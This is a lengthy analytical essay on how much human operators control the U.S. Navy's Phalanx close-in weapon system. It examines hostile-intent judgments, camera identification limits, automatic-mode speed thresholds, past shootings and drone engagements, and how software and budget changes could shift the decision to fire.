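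The 2026 fighting with Iran bears more directly on whether an operator has time to decide. The United States and Israel began strikes in late February, and a ceasefire followed in April. On 4 May, Iran attacked the destroyers USS Truxtun and USS Mason as they passed through the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of Project Freedom* (2026), Iran used missiles, drones and small craft, and the American commander in the region said his forces had destroyed half a dozen boats. Iran denied losing them.

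Three days later, the same two ships and USS Rafael Peralta came under a heavier attack. CENTCOM (2026), the U.S. military command for the Middle East, confirmed that Iran had launched missiles, drones and small boats, and said that none of them had struck an American ship. CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* cites unnamed officials who said that swarms of fast boats had come close enough for the warships to open fire, and that the ships had used their 5-inch guns and close-in weapon systems over several hours. On American destroyers, the close-in weapon system is normally Phalanx.

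This is the best public evidence that sailors have used Phalanx in a fight with small boats. The officials said that gun crews on deck "also engaged the attacking boats", which suggests that the larger guns had fired at boats too. But Iran was launching drones and missiles during the same fight, and Phalanx may have fired only at those. The officials did not say what the gun hit, if anything, or which mode the crews used. If the crews fired it at boats, they probably used the surface mode, because the automatic mode ignores slow targets.

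The number of targets a ship has shot down doesn't show whether a Phalanx operator has time to decide. The destroyer USS Spruance returned to San Diego on 13 November 2026 after nearly a year at sea. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that it shot down 12 drones and 4 anti-ship cruise missiles. *La Marina de EEUU confirma que el destructor Spruance derribó 12 drones*, OKdiario's Spanish report on the Navy's announcement, notes that the Navy did not specify which weapons the ship used, or where and when it shot down each target. A destroyer can also use missiles or its 5-inch gun against drones, so the 12 may include many Phalanx engagements or none.

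The ship's captain, Commander Leigh Tate, spoke of cruise missiles and "one way attack waves" but declined to give specifics. KPBS's *USS Spruance back in San Diego after almost a year of fighting* (2026) describes only one gun action, in April, when the crew used the 5-inch gun to disable the engine of an Iranian ship trying to run the American blockade. CENTCOM (2026) reported that its forces had shot down four one-way attack drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 June, again without naming a ship or weapon.

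No public account appears to confirm that a shipboard Phalanx has hit a drone or a boat in combat, possibly because few have come close enough. In *Ocean Warrior Defenses*, a commentary on the attacks, Osborn suggests that threats in the Middle East have seldom got through the outer defenses. He cites no figures, but this fits the Carney's experience. In its first battle, the ship fired on more than 15 targets over nine hours, an average of roughly one every half hour. The targets surely came less evenly than that, and the attack on 7 May may have been much more concentrated. Without a timeline of that fight, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether the Phalanx operators had minutes for each boat or only the few seconds calculated for a massed attack.

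## Whether an operator can tell an attacker from a bystander

Extra time helps an operator only if they can use it to learn more about the target. A missile flying at the ship is already attacking, so there is very little left to learn. With a boat, the operator also needs to know what kind of craft it is, who is aboard, and whether they mean to attack. The operator may be able to answer the first two questions by looking, but the third depends on plans that nobody outside the boat can see.

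The military term for the third question is **hostile intent**, the judgment, under the rules of engagement, that a craft is about to attack. American commanders do not have to wait for the first shot. The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying that they may defend themselves against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". In practice, sailors have to infer intent from what the boat does.

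Who is aboard a boat mainly affects how much harm a mistake would do. Iran's threats to shipping now include armed uncrewed boats, according to the U.S. Maritime Administration's *2026-004-Persian Gulf, Strait of Hormuz, and Gulf of Oman* (2026). But a fishing boat steered by an attacker may also carry people who have no part in the attack.

### Warnings and distances

A ship's crew can test a boat's intent by warning it and watching what it does. Navy Times' *US Navy issues new distance guidelines for vessels after close encounters* (2020) lists the usual measures as turning the ship away, sounding the horn, firing flares and finally firing warning shots. Each gives an innocent crew another reason to turn back, so a boat that keeps coming looks more and more like an attacker. The test fails if the people aboard don't notice the warning, don't understand it, or want to provoke the ship without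 attacking it.

On 15 April 2020, eleven armed boats of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy repeatedly crossed close ahead and astern of six American vessels in the northern Persian Gulf, according to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*. One passed within 10 yards of a Coast Guard cutter's bow. The American crews used the radio, horn blasts and loud acoustic devices. The Iranians did not reply for about an hour, then answered the radio and left. The Americans knew what the boats were, whose they were and that they carried weapons, but could not tell from this whether they would attack.

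The next month, the Navy issued a notice to mariners advising all vessels to stay at least 100 meters from American naval vessels in international waters and straits. It warned that armed vessels inside that distance "may be interpreted as a threat". Seapower dates the notice to 20 May, while Crisis Group (2020) dates the warning to 19 May. A Pentagon spokesperson called the distance a "bright-line rule", but *US Tells Gulf Mariners to Stay Clear of Its Warships* (Stewart and Ali, 2020) reports that a U.S. official said the rules of engagement had not changed. Both statements can be true if the line is meant for mariners. Because the notice says "may", the captain still decides, and can hold fire inside 100 meters or open fire well outside it.

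A captain who wanted to stop an explosive boat with Phalanx would have to fire well before it came within 100 meters. At 45 knots, a boat covers that distance in about 4 seconds, and the National Research Council considers the gun less effective even at 500 meters. The notice also refers specifically to armed vessels, but a suicide boat may show no weapon. The notice is better suited to harassment of the kind seen that April.

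During the 2026 fighting with Iran, the U.S. Maritime Administration told American-flagged ships to stay at least 30 nautical miles from Navy ships, far more than the distance recommended earlier, so that warship crews would not mistake them for attackers. It also told them to answer radio calls from coalition navies. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *JMIC Advisory Note 006-26* (2026), a notice to merchant shipping dated 29 May, recommended the same distance. Ships could not always comply, because the Strait of Hormuz is less than 30 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point.

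The war also made harmless ships harder to recognize. Jamming and false signals disrupted satellite navigation, so a merchant ship could stray toward a warship without knowing it. The Maritime Administration advised crews to ignore radio calls in which Iranian forces told them to change course. A crew unsure who was calling might ignore an American warship too, and the crew's silence would look suspicious.

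### What the thermal camera shows

The Navy has not published the distance at which an operator can identify a boat with the Block 1B camera, but we can estimate it roughly. This estimate assumes that the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 2 degrees at full magnification. Under the Johnson criteria, a common engineering rule of thumb, a viewer has even odds of noticing an object about 2 pixels across, recognizing its general type at 8 pixels and identifying it more exactly at 13. The table shows how many pixels three objects would fill.

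| Distance | Boat, 3 m wide | Person, 0.5 m wide | Rocket launcher, 0.1 m wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 nautical miles (9,260 m) | 6 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 3,000 m | 18 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 1,490 m | 37 | 6 | 1 |
| 300 m | 183 | 31 | 6 |

With this camera, the operator would see a small warm shape at 5 nautical miles and could probably tell what type of boat it was by 3,000 m. When the boat reached the gun's effective range, the people in it would still look like blobs. A rocket launcher would not fill 8 pixels until the boat was about 230 m away, though the operator might recognize it sooner by its length. A better camera would increase all these distances, and haze, spray and a rolling ship would reduce them, but in either case the operator could tell what type of boat it was long before seeing what the people in it were holding.

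Thermal cameras have other limits because they form the picture from heat. Engines, exhaust and people usually stand out, but a painted name or flag may not, because the paint is at nearly the same temperature as the surface around it. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the radiation that these cameras detect, so a closed wheelhouse hides whoever is inside. Explosives below deck are also hidden. In a Persian Gulf summer, the sea and air can be nearly as warm as human skin, which makes people harder to pick out.

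Many American warships carry a larger camera system above the bridge, the Mark 20, which combines thermal and ordinary video with a laser range finder. Its maker, L3Harris, described a typical use in The War Zone's *U.S. Warships Have This Seldom Discussed But Very Powerful Optical Targeting System*. The ship's radar detects a suspicious craft in a busy sea lane, the camera turns toward it, and the crew uses the pictures to "verify the hostile intent". The pictures cannot always verify intent. They may show a mounted gun or a man aiming one, which is good evidence, but a boat packed with explosives may give no such sign.

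L3Harris withheld the Mark 20's ranges but said it was meant to detect and track small targets beyond the deck gun's reach in most conditions. The War Zone puts that reach at nearly 15 miles and considers the Mark 20 notably more capable than the smaller camera on Phalanx. On a ship with both, the Phalanx operator might do better to ask colleagues what they can see through the Mark 20. Those colleagues can also inspect a boat without pointing the Phalanx at it.

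### The fishing boat off Dubai

On 16 July 2012, a security team on the U.S. Navy supply ship USNS Rappahannock fired a .50-caliber machine gun at a small motor boat that was approaching the ship near the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai. The boat was a fishing boat with an Indian crew. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout* (2012) reports that the shooting happened at about three in the afternoon, killing one fisherman and injuring three others.

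Accounts of the warnings differ. The Navy's first statement, *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, 2012), described repeated attempts to turn the boat away with a series of planned non-lethal measures. gCaptain reported spoken and radio warnings as well as warning shots. The Navy's later investigation highlighted only two warnings, a laser device and warning shots from the machine gun. A Navy spokesman said the event lasted less than two minutes, leaving little chance to try anything else. The surviving fishermen said nobody had warned them.

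Both sides may have been telling the truth. A laser is hard to notice in bright afternoon sun, and a crew may not hear gunfire over an engine or realize that it is a signal. The fishermen may not have known that the security team was signaling them, and the team took their lack of response as a sign of attack.

The investigators concluded that the boat's speed, apparent collision course and failure to respond had made it reasonable to see "an imminent threat", and that the use of force was appropriate. Dubai's police chief called the decision to shoot a "clear misjudgment". He had earlier said that the boat was "in its right course" and posed no danger, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*. The article also reports that the Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates.

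These verdicts are partly about different questions, since the Navy judged whether the sailors had good reason to believe they were under threat, and the police chief judged whether they really were. Sailors can follow the rules of engagement and still kill someone harmless. The Navy paid the dead man's family 500,000 rupees. Its spokesman called the incident "regrettable" and acknowledged that earlier attacks had shaped the rules, naming the bombing of the Cole and a 2004 explosion on a dhow, a traditional wooden boat, that killed three servicemen from USS Firebolt.

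The Rappahannock team themselves chose the target, aimed and fired, and still killed a fisherman. Requiring a human order also failed to prevent a mistake in 1996, when an A-6 was shot down after the order came too early. But the Rappahannock case is a poor argument for automation, because a computer would also have used speed and course, two of the three signs the team relied on. A person adds protection by noticing other things, such as nets or a crew at work. In those two minutes, the team either saw nothing like that or did not find it reassuring.

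This case did not involve Phalanx. A Phalanx operator might have had a closer view of the boat through the camera than the gunners had, but would probably have been watching a screen inside the ship and would have relied on others to issue the warnings. Phalanx is a poor weapon for warning shots, because even at its slower rate it fires 50 rounds a second.

### Why careful judgments can still be wrong

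Attackers are rare in peacetime, so false alarms are common even when sailors judge well. Suppose that 10,000 boats come close to warships and one of them is an attacker. Suppose crews recognize 99 percent of attackers and mistake only one harmless boat in 1,000 for an attacker. They would still wrongly suspect about ten harmless boats, and only about 9 percent of the boats they judged hostile would be attackers.

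In a battle where 1,000 of the 10,000 boats were attackers, however, crews with the same skill would correctly identify 990 of them and wrongly suspect 9 other boats, so about 99 percent of their hostile judgments would be right. The figures are invented, but they show why nobody can use an operator's record in battle to infer how reliable that operator is in a crowded strait in peacetime.

Standoff distances can reduce false suspicions by keeping harmless boats away. In the peacetime example, if a notice kept nine in ten harmless boats away, naval crews would wrongly suspect about one boat instead of ten, and about half of their hostile judgments would be correct. This works only if boat crews know the rules. After the Rappahannock shooting, Emirati authorities and the Fifth Fleet, which commands U.S. naval forces in the region, arranged for flyers in five languages. The flyers warned boat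 crews to keep away from naval vessels and to watch for lasers, flares and warning shots, The National reported.

### Two drones with uncertain purposes

Warnings are less useful against a drone. Its controller may be far away and not listening to the radio, or someone may have programmed its whole route before launch.

On 3 February 2026, the U.S. military announced that a fighter from the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln had shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone over the Arabian Sea. The ship was about 500 miles from Iran's southern coast, according to The War Zone's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone*. Captain Tim Hawkins, a military spokesman, said the drone had "aggressively approached" the carrier with "unclear intent". He said it kept coming "despite de-escalatory measures", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He described the shootdown as self-defense.

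The Navy called the drone's intent unclear, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that calls for demonstrated hostile intent. It may have treated the drone's continued approach as a sufficient demonstration. Commanders may also accept weaker evidence when the target has nobody aboard. The Navy would find it much harder to justify firing at a crewed boat whose intent it called unclear. The main risk in shooting down the drone was political, since the United States was then threatening military action against Iran.

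The drone's movements may not have revealed its intent either. The Maritime Executive's *Fighter from USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* describes the track of an Iranian drone in the area that sped up and dropped from 12,000 to 3,000 feet, though this may not have been the drone that the fighter shot down. A crew could interpret the maneuver as hostile, but a surveillance drone might descend in the same way to get a better view of the carrier.

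In the other case, the drone's target was unclear. On 13 December 2023, the destroyer USS Mason was responding to reports of an attack on an oil tanker when it shot down an attack drone that officials traced to the Houthis in Yemen. According to *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023), a defense official said the drone was "headed in the direction of the ship" but did not specify whether it was aimed at the Mason.

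This doubt mattered much less than the doubt about the Abraham Lincoln's drone. A one-way attack drone is a weapon whichever ship it is aimed at, so a crew that correctly identifies one knows most of what it needs to know about intent. The same is not true of a surveillance drone or a speedboat. Operator control will therefore probably work better against attack drones than against boats, if the crew can tell the types of drone apart.

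A fighter pilot can fly up to a drone and inspect it far from the ship. By the time a drone is close enough for Phalanx, the operator may see only its thin wings and small body head-on, and may have less than half a minute before it reaches the gun's inner limit. The crew therefore has to do much of the identification earlier, with other sensors and aircraft.

### The land version and friendly aircraft

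The U.S. Army uses a land version of Phalanx, often called C-RAM, to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its gun mount is almost identical to the Block 1B's. DVIDS's *Protecting the force* describes how the Army has used it to protect Bagram Air Field in Afghanistan. Defense Daily's *U.S. Forces Use C-RAM To Take Out Rocket Aimed At Kabul Airport* reports that C-RAM hit one of five rockets aimed at the airport during the 2021 withdrawal. Both airfields were in use, so friendly aircraft could be flying close to the gun.

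An incoming mortar round is easy to identify. It has no crew, hardly anything else follows the same steep arc, and the radar can predict where it will land. Aircraft are harder to identify because shipboard Phalanx cannot read the coded replies that distinguish friendly ones. In his 2007 presentation for Raytheon, Martin includes an optional radar at the site that can read these replies. He also lists positive identification of targets and adjustable no-fire sectors among the features such a site needs. Because the presentation was meant to promote the system, it is better evidence of what the designers considered important than of how well the deployed guns worked.

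At Joint Base Balad in Iraq, where soldiers and sailors ran the system together, someone also had to confirm that an attack was real (Twist, 2010, *Counter-attack System Brings Soldiers, Sailors Together*). Sergeant Brandon Breed, who worked in the system's operations center, said his team had the main responsibility for confirming possible threats. "I'm the person that acknowledges the incoming attack," he said. A person was therefore involved early in the sequence, but Twist doesn't identify who gave the gun permission to fire.

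*FM 3-01*, the U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defense, gives the general rule that air defense crews fire under the joint force commander's directives, through people to whom the commander has delegated authority. The manual distinguishes positive from procedural control. In ordinary military usage, positive control means identifying and tracking aircraft as they fly, and procedural control means agreeing in advance on routes, heights and times for friendly aircraft to use.

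A mortar round usually lands within a minute, too soon for a senior officer to consider each one, so the commander probably delegated the decision to the crew in the operations center. Martin also lists an autonomous mode for the land version, and it is unclear from these accounts whether every burst at Balad needed a human order. When one was needed, the person giving it probably had to check that the alarm was genuine and that no friendly aircraft was in the way. This is a much narrower task than judging what the people in a boat intend.

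Drones make the land operator's task more like the one at sea. An American brigade that defended bases in Iraq and Syria faced more than 170 attacks, according to the Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*. The attackers preferred one-way attack drones, which were usually small and propeller-driven and sometimes flew less than 100 feet above the ground. These drones do not follow a shell's arc, and friendly drones may use the same airspace, so the crew has to identify the target as well as check for aircraft near it. The Army still trains its C-RAM crews against drones, and in August 2025 they held their first live-fire exercise with the gun at Fort Bliss, Texas, in over a decade, U.S. Central Command reported.

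### People behind the target

Even when the operator identifies an attacker correctly, rounds that miss can hit bystanders. NavWeaps gives the standard Navy round a maximum range of 5,500 m, nearly four times its effective range of 1,490 m. Stray rounds can therefore endanger people across an area about 14 times as large as the one the gun can usefully defend.

The 5,500 m figure applies when the barrel points up at 45 degrees, and a shot at a boat is much flatter. A round fired level from 15 m above the water hits the surface in about 1.75 seconds, after travelling less than 2 km. It may then skip off the water and continue. Against a low-flying drone, the barrel points slightly upward and the rounds travel further. The stray rounds that hit the Missouri travelled about 3 miles.

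The Army reduced this danger on land by using different ammunition. C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out, so that live rounds do not fall on the base or its surroundings. Martin warns that the Navy's standard round "could be lethal" there. The self-destructing rounds still drop fragments, so they do not eliminate collateral damage, as Martin claims they do, but they certainly reduce the risk.

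A shipboard gun loaded for missiles fires the same solid rounds at a boat, so the operator or someone else on the ship has to check what lies beyond the target before the order to fire. A camera with a 2-degree view would show a strip only about 190 m wide at 5,500 m, and the line of fire swings as the gun follows a crossing boat. Lookouts and the ship's navigation radar can watch the water outside the camera's view. If they report a ferry behind the attacker, the captain may have to delay the shot or use another weapon.

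## What keeps boats and slow aircraft out of the automatic mode

An operator can protect a ferry or a fishing boat only if the gun does not fire at it automatically. The barrier could be a mechanical stop that takes workshop time to remove, a software rule that takes a new version of the program to change, a setting that an operator can change in moments, or an order. For Phalanx, the public evidence points mainly to a setting, the minimum target speed, which the crew uses under orders. The software may contain firmer limits, but the Navy has not described any.

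The Phalanx Block 1B mount can point at a boat and fire when an operator gives the order, so nothing in the mount itself keeps boats out of the automatic mode. According to NavWeaps, mechanical stops and software prevent the gun from firing into the ship's own structure, but these restrict where the barrels can point regardless of the target.

### What a lower minimum speed would admit

The operator can adjust the automatic mode's minimum and maximum target speeds by hand. The Navy has not published the usual limits or how far an operator can move them, so the table uses three invented minimums. The target speeds in the table are typical values.

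| Object | Speed | Minimum 100 m/s | Minimum 40 m/s | Minimum 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching missile | 300 m/s | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approaching helicopter | 70 m/s | Ignored | Passes | Passes |
| Approaching light aircraft | 60 m/s | Ignored | Passes | Passes |
| Approaching attack drone | 50 m/s | Ignored | Passes | Passes |
| Approaching fast boat | 23 m/s | Ignored | Ignored | Passes |
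| Hovering helicopter | 0 m/s | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

A minimum speed low enough to include the drone, at 50 m/s, also includes the light aircraft and the helicopter, which usually carry people. With a maximum of 55 m/s, the gun would ignore the light aircraft, but it would also ignore the missile, at 300 m/s. The two limits form a single band, so any setting that includes both the drone and the missile also includes every speed in between. Software with separate bands for drones and missiles would avoid that problem, but a light aircraft flying at the drone's speed would still fall within the drone band.

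The gun's other tests are whether a contact is getting closer and whether it could maneuver to hit the ship, and they would exclude few of these aircraft. Even an aircraft that will pass harmlessly to one side gets closer until it draws level with the ship. Suppose the gun opens fire at 2 nautical miles, and a light aircraft flying straight at 60 m/s passes one nautical mile from the ship. The aircraft would be within range and approaching for about 53 seconds. If the computer applies the speed limits to closing speed, a minimum of 40 m/s would shorten this to about 26 seconds.

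The maneuver test is also less useful for slow aircraft, because they can turn more tightly. In a 45-degree bank, a jet at 250 m/s has a turn radius of about 6.4 km, while a light aircraft at 60 m/s has one of only about 370 m. The light aircraft could therefore turn toward the ship from almost any course. The exact rule is not public, and the computer may calculate this differently.

A minimum speed of 20 m/s would also admit the fast boat. At that speed, its echo differs enough in frequency from those of most waves that the radar might hold a track, at least in calm water. The computer could not easily reject the boat by its height either, because at 2 nautical miles a missile 5 m above the water and a boat's cabin roof 2 m above it differ by less than 0.05 degrees in elevation.

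The computer may also apply other tests. NavWeaps mainly describes the original model, but its data page notes that Block 1 matches burst length to the type of target. The computer must therefore sort targets by type in some way, and programmers could use the same sorting to exclude boats, though no public source confirms that they have.

Captains also have a practical reason to keep the minimum speed high. Large birds can fly at 20 m/s, and the gun handles only six threats at a time. If a captain lowered the minimum to catch drones, harmless contacts such as birds might fill the computer's list when a missile arrived.

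### The Baseline 2 radar

The Navy's newer digital radar for the gun, Baseline 2, may have removed part of the technical obstacle to tracking boats. *CIWS Mods*, a summary of Navy budget papers by HigherGov, a company that tracks government spending, describes a more sensitive radar with digital processing, a low-noise signal source and wider Doppler coverage. The summary also reports that the radar is better at tracking advanced missiles and "asymmetric threats", which include small boats and drones.

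The low-noise source matters most near the water. Every radar's transmitted frequency fluctuates slightly, which spreads the strong echo from the waves into neighboring frequencies, where it can mask the weaker echo of a drone or a boat. A steadier signal reduces that spread. The wider Doppler coverage presumably lets the radar measure a greater range of speeds, though the summary does not specify whether it adds faster speeds, slower speeds or both.

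The radar can therefore probably track some boats without the camera. A Raytheon business-development official, who was promoting the upgrade, went further and said that Baseline 2 gave the gun its "surface mode". That can't be literally true, because Block 1B had a surface mode years earlier with the older radar. He may have meant that crews could now use radar to find and follow low targets they had previously followed only with the camera.

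These descriptions cover tracking boats but do not mention firing at them automatically. The U.S. Navy's 2021 fact file still limits automatic engagement to missiles and high-speed aircraft, although the Navy had planned to finish fitting the new radar across the fleet before then.

With the old radar, the gun might not have followed boats reliably enough for a captain to use automatic fire against them. Now that the new radar tracks them better, the operator's role may depend only on the software, the settings and orders.

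### When the ship's combat system directs the gun

Phalanx can work alone or under the ship's combat system, the computers that combine reports from the ship's sensors and assign its weapons. The original model and the first versions of Block 1 had no link to a ship's self-defense system, according to NavWeaps. Block 1A added a basic link, which also let a ship use the gun's radar to engage targets with the Rolling Airframe Missile.

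FAS describes an upgrade called Baseline 2C, separate from the Baseline 2 radar, that connects the gun more closely to the command system. The command system controls the gun's sensors, target reports, "mode employment, and doctrine". In naval combat systems, doctrine usually means preset rules, such as an instruction to engage any contact that meets certain conditions of speed, distance and direction. The crew writes or activates the rules beforehand, and the computer applies them when a contact appears.

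This could move the decision away from the sailor at the gun's own console. The Ship Self-Defense System can recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, fire the ship's weapons itself. A Phalanx under its control could fire without the gun's operator choosing a target, though someone must first have put the larger system in automatic mode. It is unclear from public descriptions whether the system could assign a boat to Phalanx in this way.

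Integration may also make mistakes less likely. The Ship Self-Defense System combines radar tracks with the coded replies that identify friendly aircraft, which Phalanx cannot read. A gun that uses the combined data could avoid firing on a friendly helicopter that it would otherwise treat as a threat. But this depends on the larger system's rules, and the helicopter's crew would have to trust settings that they can't see.

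The land version is partly comparable. According to NavWeaps, the C-RAM network detects an incoming round, turns on warning lights and "authorizes the modified Phalanx to open fire", which literally means that a computer gives permission. But at Balad a sergeant acknowledged each incoming attack, so this authorization may have included a person's consent.

The word "autonomous" also causes confusion. A Navy notice to potential contractors, BidNet Direct's *Sources Sought for the MK 15 Close-In Weapon System*, describes the weapon as operating "either autonomously or integrated with a combat system". "Autonomously" here means without the ship's combat system, not without a person. Martin probably meant the same when he listed autonomous operation among the benefits of Block 1B, so his phrase is poor evidence that Phalanx can fire at boats without an order.

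### How the Navy changed two other weapons

The Navy has already adapted the Rolling Airframe Missile, which was built to shoot down missiles, for use against other targets, including boats. It did so largely through software, without designing a new missile. The U.S. Navy's *Ship Self Def (Engage: Hard Kill)* (2015), a budget document, attributes the addition of helicopters, aircraft and surface craft to a software update called Block 1A and an upgraded launcher. GAO had earlier expected the change to need only software.

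The budget document does not specify who chooses the target when a crew fires the missile at a boat, so it shows only how a weapon's capability can grow. According to the document, the missile needs no help from the ship after launch. Anyone who wants to prevent a mistake therefore has to act before launch, whereas a Phalanx operator may be able to stop a burst after the first rounds.

SeaRAM, the missile-armed variant of Phalanx, keeps the Block 1B camera and threat evaluation. The U.S. Navy's fact file on SeaRAM describes it as automatic against missiles and high-speed aircraft, the same two groups as for Phalanx. The software in both weapons may therefore limit automatic engagement to the same targets, though the Navy may just have reused the wording.

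The Sea Sparrow missile system is a better example for critics who expect operators to lose their role. The same 2015 document describes a program to automate its radars and launchers, at a cost of $4.26 million in fiscal year 2014. The program "eliminates all MK 57 watch stations", the posts from which sailors ran the system, and passes control directly to the Ship Self-Defense System. People at the larger system's consoles may still decide when to fire, but nobody has the sole job of watching Sea Sparrow. If the Navy did the same with Phalanx, sailors would have to divide their attention between boats, missiles and aircraft.

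### What the Navy is paying for

Recent budgets show no clear sign of such a change to Phalanx. HigherGov puts the Navy's 2026 request for modifying these weapons at $8.1 million, compared with $107.2 million spent in 2015. The money covers radar kits, conversions to Block 1B, an ammunition feed that jams less often, and an electric gun drive that controls the rate of fire better. The summary mentions drones only as one of the threats the weapon has to counter.

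Research money under the Phalanx name has gone to work that would not change how the gun handles boats. HigherGov's *Ship Self Defense (Engage: Hard Kill)*, on the 2025 budget, describes a project to fit the newest Rolling Airframe Missile to the related launchers on Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, which would help against groups of missiles.

In 2015 the U.S. Navy had more than 250 of these guns, with a basic design over 20 years old, and it budgeted $5 million to study both a refresh and a successor. The 2019 edition of the Navy's budget document lists a redesign of the operator's control stations as part of the refresh. A year later, the Navy postponed that work along with new electronics, although Congress had added $7 million for a "Next Generation Phalanx". The design of new stations will matter as much as any formal rule, because they could give operators a better picture or let them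 approve a list of targets with less thought.

The largest relevant request for 2027 concerns small drones in general. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D* reports that the office that speeds up work on counter-drone weapons requested $580.3 million. The report does not connect that money with Phalanx. Budget summaries also leave out a great deal, and a small software change might never be listed separately.

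### Would mass drone attacks justify automatic fire?

Attack drones create the strongest pressure to lower the speed limit, because they have nobody aboard and can arrive in groups too large for one operator to handle. By the earlier calculation, automatic fire would help most when the crew has not yet identified the drones, which is also when a mistake is most likely.

A captain could use the manual air mode to get some of the benefit without giving up the order to fire. If the speed limits work the same way there as in automatic mode, lowering the minimum would make the computer recommend firing at drones too. The operator would no longer have to search for each drone with the camera, but might start approving every recommendation in a busy attack.

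Automatic fire at slow aircraft would be easiest to justify for a few minutes, far from civilian air routes, with the ship's own helicopters on deck or well away. It would be reckless near an airport or an offshore oil field, because the gun would respond to a passing helicopter much as it does to a drone. A machine-learning classifier using the camera image might distinguish helicopters from drones better, but the Navy would have to show that it works on small, distant shapes at night and in haze.

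The case for automatic fire at boats is much weaker. Most boats have people aboard, many harmless ones move like attackers, and under the earlier assumptions the gun runs short of ammunition once the operator no longer limits its fire. An uncrewed explosive boat would have no one aboard to harm, but many harmless boats would still move like attackers.

The Navy has so far responded partly with better sensors and other weapons. Its 2015 budget document describes Stalker, a long-range camera system with a laser range finder, as a response to an urgent request for help against swarms of fast boats. The stated resolution is one foot at 10 nautical miles. Identifying a boat earlier gives an operator more time to judge intent from its behavior. No camera can determine intent reliably, although the document claims that Stalker "determines intent".

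More guns also reduce the pressure on each operator. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System*, reports that a destroyer, USS Mustin, has received a Mk 38 Mod 4, a mount with a 30 mm cannon and a .50-caliber machine gun that is especially useful against drones. The Navy ordered 22 more on 7 October 2026 for $197 million, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Upgrading Its Destroyer Deck Guns*. Sailors operate the mount remotely, and it can fire shells that burst in the air near a target. (SlashGear wrongly gives Phalanx a caliber of 30 mm, so its technical details need some caution.)

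Defense Daily's *Navy Investing In Guns, Pushing For Counter-UAS Mission With HVPs* also quotes Navy program managers who describe new spending on naval guns as a cheaper way to counter drones. If these weapons stop most drones and boats further out, Phalanx crews will have less reason to lower the speed limit. The Navy is not about to retire Phalanx, though, as Seapower reports a $205 million production contract with work through 2029.

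### Who can change the limits, and who can check

The ship's command chooses the mode, but NavWeaps does not specify whose permission the operator needs to adjust the speed limits. The captain or a senior officer would normally decide this, and the fleet may issue standard settings. The captain is still bound by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which restricts how commanders use autonomous weapons as well as how engineers modify them.

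Software changes involve more people. Raytheon designs the weapon's upgrades for the Navy, and a Navy program office manages them. According to an undated U.S. Navy research topic, upgrading one of these short-range weapons also requires an update to the ship's combat system that takes years to develop and more years to install. In 2015, for example, the Navy planned three years of development and a fourth year of testing for one set of fixes to the Rolling Airframe Missile, with changes to the missile, the launcher and their link to the combat system.

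The delay inconveniences the Navy, but it gives officials and testers time to notice a change in who decides to fire. The proposed research would shorten it to two months. A new coordinator that uses artificial intelligence would take over managing engagements by several weapons, including Phalanx, from the combat system. The weapons might still need an order to fire, but the research topic does not describe the operator's role. If updates arrive every two months, the Navy can no longer rely on the delay to catch changes in operator control and will need a deliberate check for them.

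War can shorten the schedule even without a new coordinator. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reports that by March 2024, about five months after the Houthi attacks began, the Navy and Lockheed Martin had developed and fielded software updates for destroyers in the Red Sea. The updates concerned the Aegis combat system, not Phalanx's modes, but they show how quickly the Navy can change a ship's software when sailors are under fire.

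Outsiders can verify very little of this. A photograph can show whether a mount has a camera, but not the mount's mode, speed limits or software version. After an accident, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the mode, as they did for the Stark and the Yugiri, but the public learns the result only if a navy releases it. After the Gravely shot down a missile in 2024, officials did not disclose the gun's mode.

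The Navy has good reason to keep the speed limits secret, because an enemy who knew the minimum could build a drone to fly just below it. It could still disclose whether the software ever permits automatic fire at a surface contact, which would tell an attacker much less. A live demonstration would be weak proof of the Navy's answer, since an operator could change the settings after the inspectors left.

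A proposed treaty limit on target types would need firmer controls, such as a minimum speed that the crew cannot override, a record of every change of mode, and independent examination of the software. Even then, a fixed minimum speed would protect boats better than aircraft. A minimum of 40 m/s would exclude nearly every boat but still let the gun fire automatically at a light aircraft.
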